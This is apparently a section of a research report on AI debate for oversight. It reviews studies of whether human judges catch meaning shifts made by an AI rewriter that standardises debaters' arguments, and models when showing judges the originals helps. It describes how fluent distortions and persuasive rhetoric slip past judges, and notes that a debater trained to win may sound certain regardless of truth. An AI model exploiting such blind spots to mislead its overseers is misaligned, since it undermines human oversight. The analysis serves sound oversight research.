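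Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a reader can largely assess fluency from the translation alone, whereas adequacy is a relation between the translation and its source. A fluent translation may omit content, reverse a relation or change a name, and a reader who sees only the translation may not notice. It may also settle something the source left open. For example, if "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" becomes "Ravi told Mohan that Mohan's proposal had been rejected", the new sentence is clearer but adds a claim about whose proposal it was. A debate rewriter told to write clearly could easily make the same kind of change.

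This position paper's experiments tested automatic scoring programs, so only its logical point applies to human readers. Gain and colleagues use "source-free" evaluation to mean comparing a translation with a human reference translation instead of the source. COMET, a widely used scoring program, receives the translation, the reference and the source, but replacing the reference with an unrelated one changed its score over ten times as much as replacing the source did. This result is a warning about automatic measures of fidelity.

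In *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, Popović (2020) used three online services to translate 222 English film and product reviews, almost 20,000 words in translation, into Croatian and Serbian. Researchers and students who were native speakers of the target language first read only the translations and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the same translations with the English and marked whatever had changed in meaning.

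The share of words that had changed in meaning was 9.9%, almost the same as the share of distorted rewrites in the invented example. On the first reading, the readers found 45% of these changed words incomprehensible and another 25% slightly problematic. They marked nothing wrong with the remaining 30%. They also found about 5.6% of the other words incomprehensible, although the meaning of those words was intact or nearly so. Of all the words they found incomprehensible, 47% had changed in meaning.

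These readers had a hit rate of 45%, compared with 20% for the invented judge. But they were reading translations from January 2020, which contained untranslated words and wrong verb endings. A current model rewriting English would rarely make these errors. The readers also knew English well and may sometimes have guessed the original phrase from a clumsy translation. Words are also not independent cases, because one garbled phrase can make the correct words around it hard to follow.

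Omissions were harder to notice, and readers missed about 70% of them. They are also common. In *HalOmi* (2023), a collection of translations with errors marked by hand, at least 17% of translations in every language direction left something out, and at least 3% contained invented content.

Läubli and colleagues found a case in which polishing a text seems to have caused the omissions. They compared two professional English translations of Chinese news, one of which a native English speaker had given an extra check. Four translators who could read the Chinese source judged which version was more accurate, and four English revisers who saw only the English judged which was more fluent. When judging whole articles, the translators preferred the version without the extra check by 64% to 27%. The revisers favored the version with the extra check by 44% to 34%, but this difference was not statistically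 significant.

In a sample of 150 sentences, the polished translation dropped content in 62 and the other translation in 22. Läubli and colleagues attribute the losses to proofreading that favoured fluency, which makes this the closest match in the translation literature to standardisation. The experiment shows that a text can lose a good deal of content without reading any worse. It doesn't prove that the revisers would have failed to find the missing content, because nobody asked them to look for it.

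### Whether fluent errors arouse suspicion

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), an early pilot study, tested whether readers lose trust in a system that misleads them. American adults read five machine translations of news passages, one at a time. They rated how much they trusted each translation and the system as a whole, then saw a human translation and rated both again. Everyone read the same three good translations first and the same good one last. The fourth was another good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32, and a fluent one with the wrong meaning for 28.

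After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, though it recovered with the next good translation. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Even seeing the correct human translation made no clear difference to how participants rated the misleading text, which they gave 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

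With 28 people and a single misleading passage, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether participants understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the two texts disagreed. The pilot does show that clumsy wording can immediately reduce people's trust in a system, but a rewriter designed to produce smooth prose removes that warning.

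A larger study reached a similar result seven years later. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages alongside English translations and asked them to pick the picture that matched each message. Of these visitors, 63 knew no Spanish and 353 knew only some. Both groups failed to notice errors of meaning and chose the wrong picture more often when an error suggested it. Only the 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every kind.

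The type of error also had no significant effect on how confident visitors felt about their choice. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on bad translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they believed they were correct. A debate judge could be in the same position if they know the rewriter makes mistakes but still have to decide from the rewrite.

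*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) provides more encouraging evidence. In the study, 63 professional translators read English machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. Before seeing the source, they rated how likely each passage was to match its meaning (believability). They then read the source and rated how well the passage did match (adequacy). The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so ratings made without the source predicted adequacy fairly well.

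The translators based some of those guesses on sense as well as grammar. They doubted "we need a human body. we should eat it", although it is fairly fluent. But the researchers deliberately chose systems whose output varied widely in quality, and translations are easier to rank when some are close to nonsense. If every rewrite is competent, differences in fidelity will be smaller and the correlation probably weaker. Believability also correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy, and between 19% and 25% of the inadequate translations were potentially misleading.

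### How far translation resembles rewriting

A debate judge who sees only the rewrite is in much the same position as someone reading a translation with no usable source. Neither can compare the text with the original, so a change in meaning is hard to detect if the sentence still makes sense.

Many visible translation errors arise because a system has to choose among the possible meanings of a foreign word or apply another language's grammar. A rewriter working in English can leave a difficult phrase unchanged, so it will seldom make such obvious errors. Its typical errors are changes in certainty, scope and attribution, which are harder to spot. This suggests that judges would notice a smaller share of distortions in rewrites than Popović's readers noticed in translations.

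Judges have advantages that readers of a product review lack. They know what each debater is trying to prove, they see several turns, and an informed opponent may supply a missing fact. An argument also has a structure, so a missing step may be easier to notice than a missing detail in a story. How much this helps would have to be tested, and it would depend on whether the opponent sees the originals or the rewrites.

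False alarms are probably more frequent in debate. Popović's reviewers were mostly trying to describe a film or a product, so nonsense in the translation was a reasonable sign of a translation error. A debater defending a wrong answer may reason badly in the original argument, and a judge who sees only the rewrite could mistake this for the rewriter's error.

The chance that a trace indicates a distortion also depends on how common distortions are. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 fluent but inaccurate segments among 43,911 in a 2016 translation competition, or about 1%. If only 1% of rewrites were distorted, a trace with the rates in the table above would mean a 4% chance of distortion instead of 31%. So if a better rewriter produced fewer distortions, the judge would also have less reason to suspect one when a trace appeared.

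### Recognising machine writing

Other studies test whether people can tell that a machine has written or paraphrased a text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports that people detected machine-paraphrased plagiarism with 78.4% accuracy for Wikipedia text and 55.7% for scientific papers. These figures measure how accurately people detect machine paraphrasing, not how often a judge would notice a bad rewrite.

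Wahle defines a paraphrase as text that carries the same meaning as the text it replaces. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words but mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" leaves almost every word in place but reverses the advice. A reader may correctly recognise a machine's style in a faithful paraphrase, yet see nothing mechanical in a sentence whose "not" has been deleted.

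In a standardised debate, a machine has written everything the judge reads, so a judge who could detect machine writing perfectly would identify every rewrite, faithful or distorted, and still not know which ones had changed in meaning. Failing to detect machine writing doesn't show that the meaning was preserved, either. The experts in the study by Si and colleagues could not pick out the AI's research proposals after rewriting, but that result leaves open whether any proposal had lost part of its idea.

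## What a judge notices with the original alongside

A judge who can read the original next to the rewrite no longer has to guess. If the debater wrote "probably" and the rewriter dropped it, both versions are on the screen. Whether the judge notices depends on how well people compare two texts and on whether they try. (The original's wording may also sway the verdict, which is a separate cost.)

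Take the argument for the stroke drug again:

> The trial's investigators report that patients over 65 who took the drug regularly probably had fewer strokes than those who often missed doses, except among patients with kidney disease. The health service should fund the drug, because older patients have no safer treatment.

Suppose the rewriter returns this:

> Older patients lack a safer treatment. According to the trial's investigators, regular use of the drug reduces strokes in this group, except in those with kidney disease. The health service should therefore fund it.

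Much of the rewrite is faithful. It still credits the investigators, keeps the exception for kidney disease, and moves the point about safer treatments without changing it. But it drops "probably", changes "over 65" to "older", and omits any mention of the patients who often missed doses, so a correlation now reads as a cause.

### Four steps in a comparison

To catch these changes and use them, a judge has to do four things:

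1. Align the passages, which means working out which part of the rewrite corresponds to which part of the original.
2. Find the differences between matching passages.
3. Decide which differences alter the meaning.
4. Decide which of the altered meanings could affect the verdict.

The two texts are hard to match up because the rewriter changed the order. A judge who compares the opening sentences will find one about a trial and one about safer treatments. Omissions are even harder to spot. Nothing in the rewrite corresponds to "those who often missed doses", so a judge who checks each phrase of the rewrite against the original will catch anything the rewriter added but may not notice that the comparison group is missing. To find omissions, they also have to check each phrase of the original against the rewrite.

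Even when passages are well aligned, a judge can miss a difference. For example, the loss of "probably" doesn't stand out in a clause where almost every other word has changed too.

A judge needs some knowledge to decide whether a difference changes the meaning. "Have no safer treatment" and "lack a safer treatment" are equivalent. "Had fewer strokes" and "reduces strokes" look about as close, and a judge who doesn't know why the trial's comparison could mislead may accept both pairs as equivalent. Careful readers could also disagree about whether the meaning has changed. The original gives one explicit reason for funding the drug, the lack of a safer treatment, but "therefore" in the rewrite seems to make the trial a reason too.

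Whether a shift in meaning matters depends on the rest of the debate. The change from correlation to cause does little harm if the opponent accepts that the drug works and objects only to its price. But it could decide the verdict if the opponent argues that people who take their tablets regularly also look after themselves better. The judge may not know which argument the opponent will make until the opponent's next turn, after the judge has finished comparing the two versions.

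Small failures at each step add up. If a judge completes each of the four steps correctly 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones went well, they will catch a shift and judge its importance correctly in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴).

### What a difference display adds

Software can do part of this work. A common type of difference display finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, then marks everything else as deleted or inserted. If the rewriter had deleted only "probably", the display would strike out that one word of 43, leaving the judge to decide whether the deletion mattered.

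The full rewrite above keeps only 15 of the original's words in the same order, so a word-by-word display would strike out the other 28 and mark 19 words of the rewrite as new. It would mark harmful and harmless changes the same way. "Probably" would be one of the 28 words struck out, and the point about safer treatments would appear as a deletion at the end and an insertion at the beginning, although its meaning hardly changed.

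Difference displays are therefore useful for light edits, such as grammar corrections, but less useful for standardisation, which rewrites most sentences on purpose. A display that matched claims instead of words would suit standardisation better. However, another language model would probably have to do the matching, and the judge would then depend on that model to pair the right claims and report any without a match.

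### When people see the source but rate only its quality

In one experiment, readers were in a position close to the judge's, with an English original and an English rewrite side by side. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, recruited 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to try what they believed was a translation tool. The screen showed an English text, a Chinese version, and an English version supposedly translated back from the Chinese. The researchers had prepared all the texts beforehand, and the second English text was a paraphrase of the first.

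Some participants saw a paraphrase that ChatGPT-4 had written to be easy to read. Others saw the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored content that the model had simplified or left out. Two of the four originals were simple stories that ChatGPT-4 had written for primary-school readers, with sentences averaging 15 words. The other two were passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each participant read either both stories or both passages, in one type of paraphrase, and rated each paraphrase from 1 to 7.

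| Original text | Average rating, easy-to-read version | Average rating, more faithful version | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 | 0.58 (0.25 to 0.92) | 0.567 |
| *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 | 0.02 (−0.38 to 0.41) | 0.014 |

Hedges' *g* divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings, with a small correction for sample size. A value of 0.5 is conventionally considered a medium effect. Participants clearly preferred the more faithful version of the stories but showed no reliable preference in their ratings of the *Meditations*. The difference between these two results was statistically significant (*p* = .034). Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can see the source but their overall rating may not reflect what the output kept.

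The experiment does not measure how often people notice changes in meaning. Participants rated only each paraphrase's overall quality compared with the original, and nobody asked them to look for changes. Someone who noticed that a passage of Aurelius had lost half its content, but liked the clearer English, could give it the same score as someone who noticed nothing. Participants also saw only one paraphrase of each text, so they couldn't tell that a more faithful one was possible.

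There are other reasons for caution. The stories and the *Meditations* differ in genre, age, topic and length as well as difficulty, and there were only two texts of each kind. The researchers tested the two types of paraphrase in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025 rather than assigning participants to them at random, and people's expectations of AI writing may have changed in between.

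The amount of rewriting might explain the gap just as well as the difficulty of the text does. Mao and colleagues measured the proportion of all the content words in a paraphrase or its original that appeared in both. For the stories, this was 0.38 for the easy-to-read version and 0.71 for the faithful one. For the *Meditations*, it was 0.14 and 0.45. Even the faithful version of the *Meditations* was therefore heavily rewritten, almost as much as the easy-to-read version of the stories. Shared words are a crude measure of fidelity, since a good synonym lowers the score, but they do affect how easily a reader can match the two texts.

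For debate, either explanation is discouraging. A technical argument is probably closer in difficulty to the *Meditations* than to a children's story, and standardisation is a heavy rewrite by design. The study suggests that a judge who can see the original won't reliably prefer the more faithful rewrite if asked only how good each rewrite is. Mao and colleagues propose testing displays that link each part of the output to its source or flag omissions, along with separate ratings for readability and fidelity.

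### Neutral versions of Wikipedia sentences

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked readers more specific questions about a task that resembles standardisation. They gave GPT-4 Wikipedia's guidelines on neutral language and told it to make neutral the sentences that the site's volunteer editors had flagged as biased. They could then compare its revisions with the editors' own.

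GPT-4 removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. Across 200 sentences, not counting common words such as "the", it added or removed an average of 13.9 words per sentence, compared with the editors' 3.8. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted.

The researchers then showed 147 people in the United States an original sentence and two revisions, one by an editor and one by GPT-4. They marked the changes but didn't say which revision was which. Participants picked GPT-4's version as the more neutral in about 70% of cases. They found it more fluent in 65% of cases when GPT-4 had revised the sentence directly, and in 57% when it had first written a critique of the sentence.

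Participants also judged whether each revision had removed information, not counting changes that made the text more neutral. They answered yes about as often for GPT-4's revisions (41% to 42%) as for the editors' (40%), even though GPT-4 generally changed much more.

People may have missed some of what GPT-4 removed, but its extra changes may also have been mostly harmless. Ashkinaze and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. In a small check, they found unnecessary words but no new facts. The gap in the number of changes was also probably smaller in the sentences participants saw, because those came only from instructions that told GPT-4 to edit no more than necessary. The average of 13.9 includes instructions without that limit.

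Still, some of the published examples contain meaning shifts that would matter in a debate. One original contains the claim that people in Java rarely use a certain language, "especially because" they think it is out of date. One of GPT-4's revisions hedged the reason by changing this to "possibly because". The other replaced the reason with a vague phrase about changing linguistic preferences.

In another example, the original states that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor wrote "treats", which is stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in the other. GPT-4's caution is arguably an improvement for an encyclopedia. But if a debater were arguing that the clinic's treatments work, "claims to treat" would introduce a doubt the debater never expressed, and "provides services" would remove the claim altogether.

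The clinic example also shows a problem with the question participants were asked. They had to ignore any change that made the sentence more neutral, so someone who noticed that "can treat" had become "claims to treat" could correctly answer that no information had been lost. A checker in a debate would instead need to be told to report every change in what the debater asserted, even one that makes the argument sound fairer.

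Participants often disagreed about what a revision had done. On average, 66% gave the majority answer when asked whether it had removed information, and 72% when asked whether it had added any. The majority on a yes-or-no question is always at least half, so 66% is closer to an even split than to unanimity, though Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their participants' agreement as high.

Participants' answers also depended on which other version was on the screen. They said the editors' revisions added information 33% of the time when these appeared beside GPT-4's critique-based versions, and 23% of the time when they appeared beside its direct versions. The editors' revisions came from the same set of sentences in both cases.

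If a third of readers don't accept that a revision removed anything, a developer can't calculate a meaningful hit rate without first deciding what counts as a removal. Judges who are given the original therefore also need a shared rule for comparing it with the revision.

### When the judge has to remember the original

If the argument is long, both texts may not fit on one screen, or a judge might read the original first and the rewrite later. The judge then compares them partly from memory, and psychologists have studied how easily people miss a change in those conditions.

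In a text change detection experiment, people read a short passage, see a blank screen for a moment, and then read the passage again with one word possibly changed. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) used this method to test how precisely readers store a word's meaning. In one passage, the question of which man got into trouble was followed by the statement that the man with the hat was arrested. On the second reading, "hat" might become "cap", which is close in meaning, or "dog", which isn't.

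Readers usually noticed the distant change. They noticed the close one more often when the word was in focus, meaning that it answered a question raised in the passage. "Hat" is in focus when the passage opens with the question of which man got into trouble, but it is a passing detail when the opening question is what was going on that night. Sturt and colleagues conclude that readers often keep only as much of a word's meaning as they need for their purpose.

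Researchers later repeated the task with 32 students, who knew that a word might change. Half of the passages contained a change, always to a word of similar meaning. The students noticed 78% of the changes to words in focus and 66% of the changes to other words. They also reported a change in 16% and 21% of the unchanged passages, respectively.

If 10% of rewrites contained a shift, a judge who performed as the students did on words outside the focus would be right in only about one in four reports of a shift. A judge who still has the original could check each suspicion and withdraw most of the false ones, but would still miss the one-third of shifts they never suspected.

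People did much better in *Change detection*, a later experiment with pairs of sentences. Those who read both sentences in their own language noticed nearly every change. Bilingual participants read the first sentence in English and the second in French. They noticed changes more often when the changed word was in focus and when its replacement was unrelated. The bilingual task may be the better comparison for a full rewrite, because almost every word is different and the reader has to compare meanings rather than spot a changed word by its form.

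Neither version of the task is much like a debate. The readers compared one to three sentences and only had to spot a changed word, whereas a judge may have to read hundreds of words and evaluate an argument. But a judge with both texts can look back as often as they like. We therefore can't assume these hit rates hold in debate, although the effect of focus probably does. In the drug argument, the sentence about the trial is mainly about whether the patients had fewer strokes. "Probably" is about how sure the investigators are, which nobody has asked yet.

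### When people accept a reversed version of their own answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when a text reverses an opinion they have just given. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some participants rated general principles, while others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

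The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to its first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board, exposing different statements underneath. The researchers asked participants to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three now meant the opposite of what the participant had rated. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

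Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues, or 41% overall. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and many went on to argue coherently for the opposite of their original view. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a strong rating, but indifference doesn't fully explain the effect, because they still missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9.

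Later studies found widely varying rates. In *Depolarizing American voters*, which altered people's answers to a political survey, participants corrected 12% of the alterations in one experiment and 41% in another. The researchers suggest that how plausible it seemed that an answer had been changed may explain part of the difference. The first experiment used a paper trick, and people don't expect ink to change, so they may have concluded that the answers were theirs. The second used a more ordinary procedure, so participants could blame a technical fault. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the explanation is relevant to debate because a judge who knows that the rewriter makes mistakes can blame a mismatch on the rewriter and may be more willing to report it.

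People can also notice a switch without reporting it. In the first choice blindness experiment, researchers swapped photographs of faces, and participants reported only 13% of the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that such experiments don't encourage participants to report a mismatch, and that some may feel awkward about challenging the experimenter. In two experiments with 64 people, they swapped images on a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after the swaps whether or not participants reported them, and participants later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned.

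Grassi and colleagues conclude that people fail to report a change more often than they fail to notice one. The experiments used pictures, and only 11 people in the first one provided data on swaps they never reported. A widened pupil also doesn't show that someone could have said what was wrong. Still, the result is a good reason to give judges an easy way to report a suspected change in meaning instead of waiting for them to object.

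A judge who reports that a rewrite changed the meaning should also have to point to the altered passage. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, 23% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed an alteration to their own answers, but 65% of those who said so couldn't identify the altered answer.

Choice blindness is weaker evidence about a judge who has both texts than about one who relies on memory, because Hall and colleagues hid the original statements. Anyone who could see both versions would have had little trouble telling "forbidden" from "permitted". The experiments show that having read a text, or having agreed with it, does little to help someone notice a fluent reversal of its meaning. A judge who reads the original once and then works only from the rewrite therefore loses much of the benefit of having the original.

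### Which shifts a judge is likely to catch

A judge who can see both texts will probably catch most changes that put a very different word where it is easy to match with the original, such as a wrong name or a switch in the side a debater supports. A dropped hedge or missing exception is much easier to overlook, because it is seldom the focus of the sentence and the rewrite has nothing in its place to check. A judge may notice a change from correlation to cause but accept it as a paraphrase. This ranking is an inference from how the comparison works and from experiments on single words. None of the studies above measured how many such changes people find when they are planted in arguments.

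Instructions probably matter most. In an early experiment on rereading, people who weren't told to look for changes reported afterwards that they hadn't noticed the synonyms researchers had substituted. The students who knew that a word might change caught at least two-thirds of the changes, though not all of the changes were synonyms. It would be useful to tell a debate judge to check whether each claim in the original is still in the rewrite, stated with the same certainty, about the same people and supported by the same reason. Omissions would show up because the judge would start from the original.

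A general warning, such as telling a judge that "rewrites may contain errors", may help less. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested warnings on 119 people who had each made two identifications, which the researchers then altered. Participants noticed 19% of the alterations at once and 61% at some point. Warned participants noticed sooner but not more often. Warnings could have a similarly limited effect on judges of rewrites, though identifying people is a very different task from comparing arguments.

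There is little evidence that more time alone helps judges notice changes. Participants who spent longer on Hall and colleagues' questionnaire were no more likely to correct the reversals, and Ashkinaze and colleagues got similar results with and without the fastest quarter of their participants. Neither study assigned people different amounts of time, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Extra time would presumably help judges who used it to check the original claim by claim, but do little for those who just read the rewrite twice.

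Expertise helps most with deciding what a difference means. Among the museum visitors that Xiao and colleagues tested, only those with good Spanish noticed translation errors of every kind. In Hall and colleagues' study, politically active people noticed reversals of topical issues more often than reversals of abstract principles. Expertise helps less with noticing things people haven't been asked to look for. Across experiments in which people concentrated on one task while something unexpected appeared in plain view, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed it.

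A debate judge will often lack the knowledge needed to compare the rewrite with the original. A medical statistician would see that "reduces strokes" overstates what the trial found, but a health service that had a statistician to judge the argument would need the debate less.

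## What is lost when judges see the originals

Suppose the debater for the stroke drug writes, "Make no mistake, every month of delay condemns grandparents to strokes that this drug would probably have prevented." The rewriter returns, "Delaying funding would probably lead to avoidable strokes among older patients." The rewrite keeps the claim and its hedge but drops "Make no mistake", "condemns" and "grandparents". A judge who also gets the original to check the rewrite reads the words that the rewriter was supposed to remove, and a careful judge reads them closely because they are comparing the two versions line by line.

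The judge may well know that the grandparents add nothing to the argument, but this doesn't guarantee that they stay out of the verdict.

### How much persuasion comes from wording

The most direct evidence from debate comes from Liu and colleagues, who shifted verdicts by 8.6 points with rhetoric. Legal psychologists have found similar effects of presentation. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, cite research in which people judged a confession more voluntary when the camera showed mainly the suspect than when it also showed the interrogator. They also cite evidence that people find child witnesses most credible when the children appear sad. This effect is as strong in transcripts as in video, so emotion can apparently sway a reader through text alone.

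If rhetoric helps the right side as often as the wrong side, overall accuracy stays the same, although training would still reward the rhetoric. Accuracy falls if the wrong side relies on rhetoric more, which is plausible because it has less evidence.

AI models can be very persuasive, but their advantage over people seems to come largely from how much information they provide. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

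The researchers then made the AI write at human length and speed. Its messages shrank from an average of 294 words to 55, and it waited about 92 seconds before replying. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

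Hackenburg and colleagues also counted words that express conviction. The AI used fewer intensifiers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage. An earlier study they cite found the opposite for one type of intensifier, which helped explain why a language model persuaded people better than paid human persuaders.

So style probably explains little of the AI's advantage over people in these conversations, but it could still explain part of why both were persuasive. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, and the slowed-down AI did about as well. Hackenburg and colleagues did not present the same claims in different styles, so they cannot say how much of that effect came from wording. The limit on the AI also changed length, speed and the number of claims at once.

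A large number of claims can also mislead judges, since people may take it as a sign of a strong case, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But a faithful rewriter has to keep every claim, so this problem exists whether or not judges see the originals, and a word limit would do more to control it than hiding them. Showing the originals brings back their tone, vividness and polish, and the result from Liu and colleagues is the better guide to the effects of those.

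### Telling judges to ignore the style

A developer could show judges both versions and tell them to disregard how the originals are worded. Courts rely on a similar instruction when jurors hear inadmissible evidence, which the law does not allow them to consider. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006). Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025), which argues against relying on such instructions, quotes their conclusion that the remaining effect was small but "quite robust".

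A later experiment gives an idea of how much influence evidence can keep after attempts to make people disregard it. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), Americans acted as jurors in an ambiguous theft case. Some heard about an illegal phone recording in which the defendant admitted the theft, and the researchers tried four ways of getting people to disregard it. The table gives the reported odds of a guilty verdict, and the last two columns are calculated from those odds.

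| What the mock jurors heard | Odds of a guilty verdict, relative to no recording | Share voting guilty | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | 1 | 56% | – |
| Recording, no instruction | 12.52 | 94% | 100% |
| Plain instruction to disregard it | 3.63 | 82% | 69% |
| Explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 3.70 | 83% | 70% |
| Warning that disregarding it is hard, and a request to try | 2.31 | 75% | 49% |
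| Bonus of $0.50 for matching the majority of people who never heard it | 2.40 | 75% | 51% |

Every instruction reduced the effect, but about half or more of it remained in each case. These percentages are only a rough guide for debate. The researchers recruited the groups in separate waves, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. More importantly, a recorded confession is strong evidence of guilt, and some jurors may have used it because they thought it would be wrong to acquit a thief. A debate judge has less reason to want to use a debater's tone.

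Potentially biasing material doesn't always bias people, either. Engel and colleagues tested five versions of evidence about a defendant's criminal record. None significantly increased the rate of guilty verdicts among jurors, though the researchers had expected an increase.

One reply to the evidence on jurors is that people are better at disregarding something when they know why they should. Steblay and colleagues found that giving a reason may increase compliance. In the experiment with the phone recording, the legal reason worked no better than the plain instruction, but a reason to doubt the evidence itself may work better. Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, found that mock jurors disregarded a recording when they learned it was unreliable, but not when they learned it violated due process. Only jurors who enjoy effortful thinking showed this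 pattern, and they sometimes overcorrected.

A developer could give debate judges the more promising kind of reason by telling them that a debater trained to win may sound certain whether or not it is right, so its certainty is unreliable evidence. This also gives judges grounds to suspect the debater's motives. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which a lawyer questioned why the other side, or the press, had brought up damaging information. Jurors who heard the lawyer question this convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had never heard the information.

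Sandberg and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They tested four ways to get jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence: suspicion, a substantive reason, an advance promise to disregard it, and a request for advice to future jurors. None had a significant effect alone. In a second experiment with 624 people, the four together led to fewer convictions than a judge's instruction, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (*p* = .049), which tests for a difference in the predicted direction. The overall comparison of the experiment's four groups was not significant. The inadmissible evidence, an old conviction, had no significant effect on verdicts, so there was little bias to correct.

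An instruction to ignore style may be harder to follow than an instruction to ignore a recording. A juror knows which piece of evidence to ignore, but a debater's tone is part of every sentence the judge has to read for content. A judge who tries too hard to ignore tone might also mark down the more confident debater, who may be right.

### When showing the originals is worthwhile

Whether to show judges the originals depends on whether the originals prevent more errors than they cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rhetoric causes wrong verdicts in 12% of debates when judges read only originals and in 4% when they read only rewrites. If the rewriter's distortions cause wrong verdicts in another 4% of debates, the total with rewrites only is 8%.

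Now the judge sees both versions. Let *k* be the share of the removed rhetorical error that returns, and *h* the share of the distortion error that the judge catches and corrects. If both are one half, 4 points of rhetorical error return and 2 points of distortion error disappear:

4 + (0.5 × 8) + (0.5 × 4) = 10

Judges who catch half of the harmful distortions have an error rate of 10%, compared with 8% for judges who see none of the originals and 12% for judges who read only the originals.

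To state the general condition, let *E* be the rhetorical error that remains in the rewrites, *R* the rhetorical error that rewriting removes, and *D* the error that distortion adds.

- Rewrites only: *E* + *D*
- Both versions: *E* + *kR* + (1 − *h*)*D*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *kR* − *hD*. Showing the originals therefore reduces errors only if *hD* > *kR*, or

*h* > *k* × *R*/*D*

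With these numbers, *R*/*D* is 8/4, so *h* has to be more than twice *k*. The table gives the total error for several combinations.

| | Judge catches 25% of distortion error | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of removed rhetorical error returns | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 25% returns | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 50% returns | 11% | 10% | 9% |

If seeing the original brings back half or more of the rhetorical error that the rewrite removed, no judge can do better with both versions than with the rewrite alone, because *h*, the share of distortion error the judge corrects, can't exceed 1. If style were as hard to disregard as the recorded confession, *k*, the share of rhetorical error that returns, would be roughly between 0.5 and 0.7, and showing the originals would almost certainly make judgments less accurate. If *k* were only 0.1, the judge would need to correct just over a fifth of the distortion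 error to benefit from seeing the originals.

A better rewriter also weakens the case for showing originals. If the other numbers stayed the same, *h* would have to exceed 8*k* when distortion caused only 1 point of error, but only *k* when a careless rewriter caused 8 points.

The formula behind these results adds the two kinds of error, which assumes that no debate has both and that no distortion cancels out a rhetorical effect. It leaves out any mistakes that judges make because they have twice as much to read. It also leaves out false alarms, which can lead a judge to discount a good argument. If false alarms cause *F* points of error, the condition becomes *hD* > *kR* + *F*.

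A hit rate from reading experiments is also the wrong value to use for *h*, because a judge may notice that "probably" has disappeared and still reach the wrong verdict. *k* and *h* may rise together, since a judge who studies the original closely enough to find a missing exception is also exposed to its rhetoric for longer.

Finally, the formula treats the debaters' style as fixed. Once judges see the originals, persuasive wording can win debates again, and training will reinforce it. *R* could then grow with each round of training, so a design that reduces errors at first might later increase them.

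### Showing only some of the originals

A judge could see the originals for only some debates. If those debates account for a share *a* of the removed rhetorical error and a share *b* of the distortion error, showing their originals reduces errors when *bhD* > *akR*. Choosing debates at random makes *a* and *b* equal on average, so it shrinks the harm or benefit of showing every original but doesn't turn one into the other. A selective design helps only if it picks the debates in which distortion matters most.

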